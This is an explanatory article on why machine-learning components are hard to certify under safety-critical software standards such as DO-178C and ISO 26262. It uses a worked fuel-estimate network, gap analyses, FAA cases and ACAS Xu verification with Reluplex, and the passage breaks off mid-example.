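# Why machine-learning systems are hard to certify, and why the safety guidelines for them are unfinished

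## How safety-critical software is certified, and what machine learning changes

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. It runs in aircraft flight controls, car brakes, radiotherapy machines and railway signals. Most such products need certification before a manufacturer can put them into service. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or another independent body that a product meets stated requirements. Assurance is the engineering work behind that finding, and the justified confidence that the work produces. Much of the work is verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements and the finished system are right for the intended use.

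Engineers developed the guidelines for certifying safety-critical software over some forty years, for programs that people specify and then write line by line. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes this traditional approach as deductive, because programmers write down the rules, and machine learning as inductive, because the algorithm derives the rules from training data. The consequences for certification are easier to follow after considering a system with no learning in it, such as a low-fuel warning on an airliner.

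### A low-fuel warning, from hazard to approval

FlightGlobal reported that one engine stopped on a Virgin Airbus A340 and another began to lose power, but the system logic stopped low-fuel warnings from reaching the crew. Investigators recommended that fuel warnings work independently of the fuel gauges, and the European aviation regulator, EASA, agreed. It set out new rules in *NPA 2011-13* (2011), a proposed amendment to the European specifications for large aeroplanes. Under those specifications, the low-fuel alert must come on when the usable fuel in a tank falls to what the engines need for 30 minutes at cruise, and no single failure may disrupt both the alert and the gauge for that tank. EASA's *CRD to NPA 2011-13* (2012), a reply to comments on the proposal, calls this alert the crew's "last chance". The crew should learn of a problem well before then, because EASA also wants alerts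 for leaks, trapped fuel and abnormal transfers.

A manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what would happen if each function stopped, worked wrongly or acted when it should not. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) points out that loss of a function is often the least serious of these. A false low-fuel alarm may cause a needless diversion. If the alarm fails to sound, the crew loses a safety margin but can still read the gauge. If the alarm fails and the gauge also reads too high, the engines can stop over the sea. Engineers therefore have to assess functions in combination under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on these assessments. The guidance sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effects and sets a target for each.

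| Failure condition | Typical effects | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) or less |
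| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less |

These targets apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, not to lines of code. Suppose the silent warning combined with the misreading gauge is classed as catastrophic, and each device fails once in 100,000 hours. A failed warning gives no sign that it has failed, so the fault can persist from one flight to the next. With a check every 10 hours, the chance that the warning has already failed is at most about 10⁻⁵ × 10 = 10⁻⁴. The probability of the combination is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the target. With a check every 1,000 hours, the design misses the target by a factor of 100. This calculation holds only if the two failures are independent, which they are not if one computer drives both the gauge and the warning. In any case, the FAA does not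 accept a design in which a single failure is catastrophic, however reliable the part.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. According to the FAA, British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed there were no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service, and treats it as an aid to engineering judgment.

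The hazard assessment also sets the software's assurance level, which determines how much evidence the developers must produce. In DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, Level A corresponds to catastrophic failure conditions, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor and E to those with no safety effect. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), DO-178C is one acceptable way to comply with the regulations, and a developer who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Suppose the warning is assigned Level A, the strictest level.

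The developers now write down what the software must do: the quantity at which the alert comes on, how quickly it comes on, and what happens when a sensor reading is invalid. They refine this into a design with more detailed requirements, and write code from those. As they go, they record links in both directions between each requirement and the design, code and tests that satisfy it. This practice, called traceability, exposes requirements that nobody has tested and code that does something nobody asked for.

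Testers derive their tests from the requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs, and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), meaning the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code raises the alert when the fuel is low and the reading is valid, three tests are enough: low and valid (alert), not low and valid (no alert), low and invalid (no alert). Rushby argues that MC/DC does more than make testing thorough. It also forces developers to write detailed requirements, because tests derived from the requirements cannot reach every branch of the code unless the requirements are about as detailed as the code. And it reveals code that no requirement leads to.

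Those three tests would pass even if the warning were badly designed. This warning stays silent whenever the reading is invalid, which may be just when the crew needs it. The code meets its requirement, so verification finds no error, and only someone who questions the requirement itself will find the mistake.

The outline of DO-178C reproduced in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) includes two further processes that run alongside these. Under configuration management, developers identify and control every version of the requirements, code and results, so that the aircraft flies with the version that passed verification. Under certification liaison, they agree with the authority beforehand how they will show compliance, and afterwards submit the evidence. The FAA approves the warning software only as part of an aircraft or engine, and much of the detailed oversight is done by engineers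 whom the companies employ and the FAA authorises. If the manufacturer later changes the alert threshold, its engineers must analyse what the change affects and repeat the verification that the analysis shows is needed.

Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements through the system design and the software design to the code at the bottom. The right arm runs up through tests of single pieces, the assembled software and the complete system. At each level, engineers check the product against the document opposite. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the aim is to find errors early, because errors found late cost far more to fix.

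### Why nobody measures the failure rate of the code

Nobody has measured whether Level A code fails less than once in a billion hours. The level is easy to misread as that guarantee, and Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, even prints the failure targets in the same rows as the software levels. To support the figure, a test would have to run without a failure for at least a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A sensor wears out at a rate that its maker can estimate from thousands of others, but software fails when circumstances trigger a mistake that was in the design from the start. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design mistakes.

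So the standards require more rigorous work at higher levels. Rapita counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B and 62 at C, and at the higher levels someone independent of the developer must check many more of them.

Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? Rushby calls this a conundrum, and offers an answer from earlier research on software reliability. Call a program perfect if it would never cause a safety failure however long it ran. Nobody can be sure that a given program is perfect, but careful work can raise the probability that it is. Only an imperfect program can fail, so for any one occasion on which the program has to act,

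P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

If the warning software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect, and an imperfect version would fail on one occasion in a thousand, the chance of failure on any given occasion is one in a million. More assurance lowers the first probability, but that probability is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Rushby says the subject has had little attention.

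The better argument for the standard is the safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. These crashes fit Rushby's observation that most errors in aircraft software are in the requirements. Rushby also credits the record partly to things outside any standard: a few experienced companies, scrupulous accident investigation, and aircraft that change slowly enough for committees to keep up. A faster-moving industry would not gain these advantages by adopting the standard.

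The main standards are these:

- DO-178C covers airborne software.
- ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, the process that leads into DO-178C, as Grazebrook (2025), in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, notes.
- ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it.
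- IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical-device software.
- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, and the parent of ISO 26262.

The National Academies also list DO-178C among the standards descended from IEC 61508, but this is historically wrong because the first DO-178 appeared in 1982 and IEC 61508 around 1998.

Some industries instead organise the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A standard also rests on an argument, but the people who write the standard generally do not state or record it, so an applicant sees only what evidence to produce. With a safety case, the applicant has to write the argument down and can fit it to the particular system, which is attractive for new technology that standards do not yet cover. However,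 the argument may be a bad one. Rushby reports that after a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

### When the rule comes from examples

Now change one part of the fuel system. Working out how much fuel a tank holds is awkward, because the fuel runs to one end when the aircraft pitches. Instead of deriving a formula, engineers could let a program learn the relation from examples, which is supervised learning. They fill a tank with weighed amounts of fuel, tilt it, and each time record the fuel height at two probes along with the true mass. The true mass is the label. A very small model would be

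estimated mass = w₁ × height₁ + w₂ × height₂

where the two numbers w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Training is the search for weights that make the errors small. Start with both at 10 kilograms per centimetre. Heights of 30 and 20 centimetres then give 500 kilograms. If the label is 600, the training algorithm nudges both weights up, the first a little more because its probe had the larger reading, to 10.12 and 10.08 for instance. The estimate rises to 505.2. The algorithm repeats this over all the examples, many times. A neural network learns in much the same way, but with thousands, millions or billions of weights in connected layers, and an engineer can seldom say what any one of them is for.

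A small error on the training examples proves little, since a model with enough weights can more or less memorise them. Engineers therefore measure the error on a test set that they keep out of training. (They usually keep another set, called validation data, for tuning the model, but this is unrelated to validation in the certifier's sense.) Generalisation is how well the model performs on inputs outside its training data. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), describes the generalisation gap as the difference between performance on the training data and performance on the true distribution of inputs in use. Nobody knows that distribution, so engineers use the test set in its place, and the test error is reliable only to the extent that the test set resembles the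 inputs in use.

Suppose the engineers did all their weighing in a cool hangar. Warm fuel is less dense, so an aircraft that refuels in a desert carries less fuel than the model estimates from the same heights, and the alert comes late. No part has failed, and the code runs as its programmers intended. The error comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Testing did not reveal the problem because the test data came from the same hangar.

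The usual defence is to specify the conditions in which the system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). For the fuel model, these might be a range of fuel temperatures and of pitch and roll angles. Engineers then gather data across the whole domain and design the aircraft to stop relying on the model outside it. This is feasible when the inputs come from two probes and a thermometer, but with a camera it is hard even to define what covering the whole domain means because, as the National Academies observe, every image is far from every other in raw pixels.

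Machine learning leaves much of the ordinary certification process unchanged. Engineers can assess the hazards of a wrong fuel estimate without knowing how the system produces it. Agogino and colleagues also keep the conventional processes for allocating requirements to the learned component, implementing the trained model in software or hardware, and integrating it into the aircraft. The difficulty lies between allocation and implementation, where data replace detailed requirements. Tracing a general requirement to the data is hard, especially for perception, and structural coverage provides little evidence about a network because almost any input runs all of its code. Accuracy scores are also hard to convert into safety objectives.

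According to a National Academies committee, an error rate of 5 percent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but critical subsystems have to fail at rates below 10⁻⁹. The committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close such a gap. The comparison is rough, since one figure is per picture and the other is a rate over time. It also compares a component's error rate with a target for the whole system. A fuel estimate that is sometimes wrong may be tolerable if an independent float switch still triggers the alert, but someone then has to show how often the estimate is wrong, and that it does not tend to be wrong when the switch has also failed. Engineers have had to work out, one system at a time, which parts of the ordinary certification process still apply when behaviour is learned from data, and what can replace the rest.

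## Where the existing standards do not fit: the gap analyses of 2017 to 2021

Between 2017 and 2021, engineers who work on cars and aircraft went through their safety standards to find which requirements a developer could still meet with a trained model. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviewed all ten parts of the car standard and found five areas where a trained model would need different treatment from ordinary software. All five were in the parts on hazard analysis and software development.

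The standard's methods for analysing failures still work for neural networks. A network can have faults that no ordinary program has, such as a flawed training set, but these produce a wrong output for some input, which is how most software already fails. The standard's definition of a hazard, however, was too narrow, because it covered only harm from malfunctions. A driver may stop watching the steering because the assistant seems capable, and this is dangerous even if nothing has malfunctioned.

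Salay and colleagues then checked the software techniques one at a time. ISO 26262 contains 75 of them, recommended more or less strongly depending on the ASIL. Thirty-four concern single units of software, where the researchers assumed developers would use a model. Some of the 34, such as testing at boundary values, work unchanged because the tester never looks inside the unit. Others need adapting, since reviewers cannot walk through a network line by line. About 40 percent do not apply at all because they are about code, such as a rule against using the same variable name more than once.

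The 40 percent does not measure lost safety, since a network is no less safe for having no variable names. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique and accept any mature method that serves it. More worryingly, they found that the highly recommended techniques that still work are mostly those for the lower ASILs, where failures do less harm.

A follow-up paper, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018), separated two causes of the problem: developers may lack a full specification, and people may be unable to interpret the model. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods this time and gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. They then calculated the share of the total weight that would remain in each case, averaged over the four ASILs.

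| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

An opaque model rules out inspections and walkthroughs but hardly affects testing, while a missing specification halves the number of usable methods for both verification and testing. A network that detects pedestrians has both problems, a combination the table does not include. At most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods could still be usable for such a network.

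Salay and colleagues also advised against end-to-end designs, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. ISO 26262 relies on dividing a system into components that assessors can understand separately, and any such components inside a network can change when developers retrain it. Parts of the industry have still moved toward these designs. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) describes version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software as a significant step toward end-to-end driving. ISO has since published a separate document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800.

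In aviation, the gap analysis *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) came from a project at the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research organisation at Texas A&M. The project's participants included the manufacturers Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell and Thales, as well as NASA and the US regulator, the FAA. They reviewed more than 150 papers and found a great deal on machine learning but little on assuring its safety. They expected the first models in commercial aviation to stop learning before they entered service, and judged the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient" even for those.

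A year later, SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE jointly produced *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), which EUROCAE issued as *ER-022*. EUROCAE describes it as an analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. It covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise its concerns in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They include specifications that consist of data, gaps in training data, unintended behaviour, and outputs that neither designers nor users can explain. The committee wrote the document as groundwork for a new standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

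The car and aircraft studies largely agree on where the existing standards do not fit machine learning, and many of the problems can be seen in a network small enough to calculate by hand.

### A specification made of examples

Suppose engineers train a network to estimate the fuel in a level tank from a single probe. The tank holds 10 kilograms for every centimetre of height, up to 100 centimetres. The network has three ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes its input on if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. After training, the network is

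unit 1 = ReLU(height)

unit 2 = ReLU(height − 20)

unit 3 = ReLU(height − 30)

estimate = 10 × unit 1 + 30 × unit 2 − 40 × unit 3

The training examples all came from tanks with either at most 20 centimetres of fuel or 60 centimetres, and the network gets every one right. At 60 centimetres the units give 60, 40 and 30, so the estimate is 600 + 1,200 − 1,200 = 600 kilograms. But at 30 centimetres the estimate is 300 + 300 − 0 = 600 kilograms, twice the true amount. If a separate, ordinary program raises the low-fuel alert below 400 kilograms, it will not raise the alert here.

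The examples did not specify what the network should output at 30 centimetres. The last two weights could have been 30 and −40, 3 and −4, or 0 and 0, and the network would still have fitted the examples perfectly, but only 0 and 0 gives the right answer at every height. A written requirement of 10 kilograms per centimetre would have excluded the other pairs, because it applies to every height, including those nobody measured. This is why Salay and Czarnecki reject a training set as a substitute for a specification. They also do not count success on the training examples as verification, because training adjusts the weights until the network gets those examples right.

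Where engineers can write down a complete requirement, as they could for fuel, Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard could insist on conventional programming. Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a pedestrian, because people seem to learn such categories partly from examples, and rules can capture only part of them. Partial rules can still remove some false alarms. If no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, developers can discard any detection that is taller. But such a rule does not help find a pedestrian whom the network misses.

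### Weights that trace to no requirement

In ordinary avionics software, an engineer can point to a piece of code and name the requirement it serves. No one can name a requirement that the weight of 30 serves, and this would be so even if the network worked. The weight means something only in combination with the other numbers in the network. The engineers could double the input to unit 2 and halve its weight to 15, and every estimate would stay the same.

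Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to networks because nobody chose the weights, or the lines of code that process them, to satisfy a particular requirement. Engineers may also be unable to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment after retraining a network because, as Salay and colleagues point out, training twice on the same data can produce two networks that behave alike but differ greatly inside.

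Developers can still trace requirements part of the way. Luettig and colleagues describe links from the general requirements to requirements on data and performance, and from those to the datasets. But a gap remains between the datasets and what the network does.

### Full coverage and a wrong answer

Structural coverage is useless for a network because it is so easy to achieve. The program that runs the fuel network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU function. Apart from the loop itself, its only decision is whether a number is above zero. At a height of 10 centimetres, the inputs to the three units are 10, −10 and −20, so the decision comes out both ways in a single run. That one test fully covers the network's code, even by the MC/DC measure that Level A requires, and the network's estimate of 100 kilograms is correct. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that, for neural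 networks in general, a single test case can give 100 percent coverage.

Researchers have tried measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that the tests activate, instead of counting lines of code. Here, one test at 60 centimetres activates all three units. A stricter measure might require tests that show every unit both on and off. Three tests are enough for that, and the network passes them all. The last two rows below show untested heights.

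| Height (cm) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Estimate (kg) | True mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tested) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 (tested) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 (tested) | 60 | 40 | 30 | 600 | 600 |
| 30 (untested) | 30 | 10 | 0 | 600 | 300 |
| 100 (untested) | 100 | 80 | 70 | 600 | 1,000 |

Testers could also try every combination of active and inactive units. This would expose the error at 30 centimetres, where units 1 and 2 are on and unit 3 is off, a combination the three tests did not cover. It could still miss the error at 100 centimetres, because all three units are on there, as they are at 60. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each added unit, so nobody could test them all in a network of useful size.

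AVSI found that each study of coverage measures for neural networks defined its own, with too little to connect them to established measures like decision coverage. Luettig and colleagues later concluded that neuron coverage had proved ineffective.

In an ordinary program, gaps in coverage expose code that does not trace to any requirement, though full coverage does not prove the program correct either. If a programmer had written the fuel calculation with a separate branch for heights above 20 centimetres, the test at 10 would not have executed that branch, and somebody would have asked what it was for. The loop has no such branch for a coverage gap to reveal.

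### Behaviour that nobody asked for

AVSI is concerned that neither traceability nor coverage can show that a network does nothing beyond its requirements. Reviewers cannot solve this by reading the weights. An engineer can plot the estimates of a three-unit network and see the sudden rise after 20 centimetres, but AVSI calls manual reasoning about large networks impossible. Inspecting the inputs is also unreliable, because a change too slight for a person to notice can alter the output.

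AVSI draws one parallel with ordinary practice, comparing the pruning of a network to deleting dead code, which programmers do to reduce the chance of unintended functions. Developers can often prune more than 90 percent of a network with little effect on its performance. The parallel is weak because pruning removes the units that contribute least, and the damage in the fuel network comes from the large contributions of units 2 and 3.

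Cofer gives an example from a collision-avoidance network built at Boeing. Analysts used a program that can check mathematically whether a stated property holds over a whole range of inputs. It confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another that is dangerously close and flying in the same direction, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at a set minimum distance. Such checks give better evidence than any coverage figure, but the analysts found the problem only because they had thought to check that property.

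### Training tools and unreviewed data

Aviation has a separate standard, DO-330, for the tools developers use. If a tool replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires, and nobody checks its output, the developer has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it can be trusted. Training software is an obvious candidate for qualification, since its output goes into the aircraft and could contain an error. Developers would normally check the output instead of qualifying the tool, but no one can check a network weight by weight.

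Luettig and colleagues point out that a program for storing and organising training data is hard to place in any of the DO-330 categories, because it does not write airborne software, automate verification or detect errors. Yet if it silently lost every record between 20 and 60 centimetres, the engineers could end up with the faulty fuel network. Conventional projects have few tools to qualify, but a machine-learning project may use separate tools to manage data, train the model, validate it and convert it for the aircraft's computer. Checking all their output by hand is impractical with thousands of datasets, and checking it automatically requires another qualified tool.

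The training data present a similar problem. Luettig and colleagues see them as replacing the detailed requirements from which programmers write code. Each labelled example is in effect a small requirement, and there may be too many for anyone to read. If the data are the only specification, reviewers also have nothing to check them against.

The remedy in both industries was to write requirements for the data and then verify the data against them. By 2020, AVSI had suggested that developers check the format of the data, look for missing or inconsistent values, and check whether some inputs depend on others. It also suggested that the data should be representative of the problem and of the conditions of use. The fuel records could pass the first three checks, but they are not representative, and the criteria include no way to measure representativeness.

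### The case for judging only behaviour

Some people in the industry think regulators should worry less about how developers build a system and more about what it does. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US industry group, takes this view in *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*. The association wants regulators to evaluate machine learning by its role in the whole system, and to apply the same safety requirements to systems that do the same job, whether or not they use machine learning. It wants regulators to add new rules only where they find real gaps. It expects current certification to be largely suitable for models that stay fixed after training.

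US airworthiness rules require equipment to perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions. This is a requirement about behaviour, and traceability and coverage are only means of meeting it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft of the planned aviation standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the model that will fly. The agency wants evidence about that model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

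This approach deals fairly well with the training tools, because evaluators who examine the finished model thoroughly enough need not trust the software that trained it. For a small model, it also makes up for the loss of traceability and coverage. Engineers could run the fuel network at every centimetre from 0 to 100 and find both errors without any coverage measure. At Level D, where a failure has only minor effects, little is lost anyway, because developers already treat software as a black box and test it against its requirements, as Cofer notes.

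The approach helps much less with specifications made of examples. An evaluator has to know the right behaviour to judge a system, and for a pedestrian detector that knowledge again comes from labelled data. Someone still has to review those data, and the FAA's own list of what it wants to know about a model includes whether the data are complete.

Unintended behaviour is the hardest problem for this view. AVSI notes that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a safety-critical network, just as it cannot for ordinary software. At the higher assurance levels, more testing cannot replace missing evidence about development.

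Evaluating the system as a whole helps only if some other part catches the model's errors. An independent float switch could catch the fuel network's errors, but extra copies of the network could not, since they would all report 600 kilograms at 30 centimetres. AVSI warns that engineers mostly use redundant copies to guard against hardware failures, assuming that the software is already good enough.

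The Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA, largely judge a system by its behaviour, and researchers have tried them on a real network. An applicant has to show that the defined behaviour is the desired one (intent), that the implementation is correct with respect to that behaviour (correctness), and that anything extra in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety (innocuity). None of these properties mentions code or coverage. AVSI thought the framework might suit machine learning, but warned that the claims would be no easier to justify.

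Luettig and colleagues applied the framework to a small network that identifies an LED's colour from its current and voltage. They built the argument for emergency lighting at Level A. They valued the freedom to choose evidence that suited the system, but they could not fully support several of the claims they needed: that they had defined all the relevant operating conditions, that the data represented those conditions, that they had tested enough, and that they had identified every source of unintended behaviour. These are much the same gaps the earlier studies had found, even though the framework has no clauses about code.

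The association is right that developers should not have to satisfy an objective that makes no sense for a network. It also expects current certification to largely suit fixed models, which is harder to accept unless the model is simple or its failures matter little. Cofer's proposed first steps fit that exception. A network with a few numerical inputs of known range might be acceptable even at Level A, if the developer can rule out unintended behaviour with mathematical proof or extremely dense testing. As of 2023, Cofer did not think complex networks, such as those that interpret camera images, could meet the same objectives.

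## Cockpit networks that copy a known calculation

Some of the networks that manufacturers want to put in cockpits are trained to reproduce the results of an existing algorithm or table while using less computing time or memory. Engineers can check such a network's output for any input against the original, which the makers of a pedestrian detector cannot do because they have no original to compare with.

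### Recommended Cruise Level

An aircraft's most efficient altitude changes as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The conventional algorithm takes a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network to replace it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company chose this function because its errors would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is at Level D. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), an account of an industry panel, quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the goal was "to test the certification path itself".

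That path is much shorter at Level D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews the DO-178C objectives and concludes that a machine-learning system can meet the few that apply at this level. None of those objectives concerns unintended functions. Cofer suggested that the developer of a network might also have to describe the ODD, the training data, the verification data and the basic architecture.

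Collins gave the FAA much the same information in a white paper. The paper described the network's design, its intended use and the conditions in which it should operate. It explained how Collins had collected and curated the training data, and which tools and settings it had used in training. It also included test results showing that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

The FAA handled the proposal through an issue paper, a document it uses to settle how an applicant can show compliance when a project raises something new. After more than a year of work, the FAA and the applicant agreed on a method, which the FAA recorded in approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The method applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax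 its demands.

Bezzecchi and colleagues take the project as proof that developers can certify machine learning under existing processes. That conclusion seems fair for a Level D function with a known right answer. But they do not say how accurate the network is, how many cases Collins tested or how large an error the FAA would tolerate, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tests would have caught a narrow fault like the one in the fuel network. The issue paper covers only this function, and it is an agreement about evidence rather than approval of a product.

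### Learned and learning systems

The cruise-level project follows the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones. A learned system stays fixed once it is in service, so engineers can assess it before release like any other design. A learning system keeps changing in operation. Nobody can assess every version of it, so the assurance has to cover the learning process, which the FAA treats as a lower-priority research topic.

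Ford describes the cruise-level network, a learned system, as frozen, with the same input always giving the same output. A developer may still collect data in flight and train an improved version, but that version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often updates can happen. At the panel Evans reported on, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation said regulators and industry should work out a way to update models periodically without full recertification.

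The roadmap also commits the FAA to an incremental approach. The agency doubts that a single guideline can prescribe the right evidence for every use of AI, so it wants to learn from individual projects, beginning with those where failures matter least. (EASA began with general guidance instead.) Small drones and experimental aircraft are also places to start. The FAA says Level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. The agency planned to generalise from several issue papers and publish its position on particular uses from early 2026.

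According to the FAA, the largest challenge for AI is ruling out harmful unintended behaviour, and a low-risk project at Level D can succeed without addressing it. Starting with such projects can teach both sides how to document data and operating conditions, but it gives them much less experience with the evidence that a Level A or B network would need. Most of what engineers know about that evidence comes from research on a collision-avoidance system.

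### A table too big for the aircraft

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. Its successor is ACAS X, whose drone version, ACAS Xu, can advise turns. The designers worked out the best advice in advance by modelling encounters between aircraft and minimising both collisions and needless alerts, then stored the results in a table.

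*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer from GE Aerospace has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied an early prototype that needed less than 3 megabytes.

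The prototype consists of 45 networks. Its advice depends on seven quantities, which are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The researchers limited the last two to fixed sets of values and trained a separate network for each combination, so each network takes only the other five as inputs. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the prototype gives the advice with the lowest score.

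Bad advice could turn an aircraft towards a collision. Testers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argue that this cannot rule out faults in a network, which accepts any input value between the tested ones.

The table is also an imperfect standard for judging the networks. It contains advice only for points on a grid, and the original software interpolates between them. Katz and colleagues mention that the networks can sometimes outperform the table because their outputs vary smoothly, so a disagreement between the two does not always mean the network is wrong.

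### How a solver checks every input

A solver can check all the inputs in a range without running the network on each one, because a ReLU unit either passes its input through (on) or gives zero (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the inputs that produce this pattern satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Computers are good at deciding whether such a set has a solution.

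To prove a property, the solver searches for an input that breaks it. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the failure. If no pattern contains such an input, the property holds throughout the range.

The fuel network from the previous section is small enough to do by hand. It calculates

estimate = 10 × ReLU(height) + 30 × ReLU(height − 20) − 40 × ReLU(height − 30)

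and the low-fuel alert comes on when the estimate is below 400 kilograms. With 10 kilograms of fuel per centimetre, it should come on at every height from 0 to 39 centimetres. A violation is a height in this range with an estimate of 400 or more. Unit 1 makes no difference to the cases because the height is never negative. This leaves four.

| Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Heights (cm) | Estimate (kg) | Violation? |
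|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 20 | 10 × height | No, at most 200 |
| On | Off | 20 to 30 | 40 × height − 600 | Yes, from 25 cm |
| Off | On | None | – | Impossible |
| On | On | 30 to 39 | 600 | Yes, everywhere |

The solver could stop at the first violation. If training had produced the weights 3 and −4 instead of 30 and −40, the fault would be harder to find. With both units on, the estimate would be 9 × height + 60. At 35 centimetres that is 375, so the alert comes on, and tests at every fifth centimetre would all pass. But the estimate reaches 400 at about 37.8 centimetres, so at 38 centimetres the alert stays off even though the tank holds 380 kilograms. With weights of 0 and 0, the estimate is 10 × height in every case and never exceeds 390, so the property is proved for every height in the range, including fractions of a centimetre.

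The trouble is that each extra unit can double the number of cases, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main limit on earlier solvers, and dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 or 20 hidden units.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, postpones the splitting. It treats a unit's input and output as two separate variables, and at first lets them be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only if five fixes fail to settle it. Meanwhile it keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take. If a unit's input must be positive, as with unit 1 above, the solver marks the unit as on and never splits it. The researchers often found that once the solver had split about 10 percent of the units,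 all the others were settled.

No such trick is sure to work on every network, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by translating a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into networks. The statement "A or B or C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

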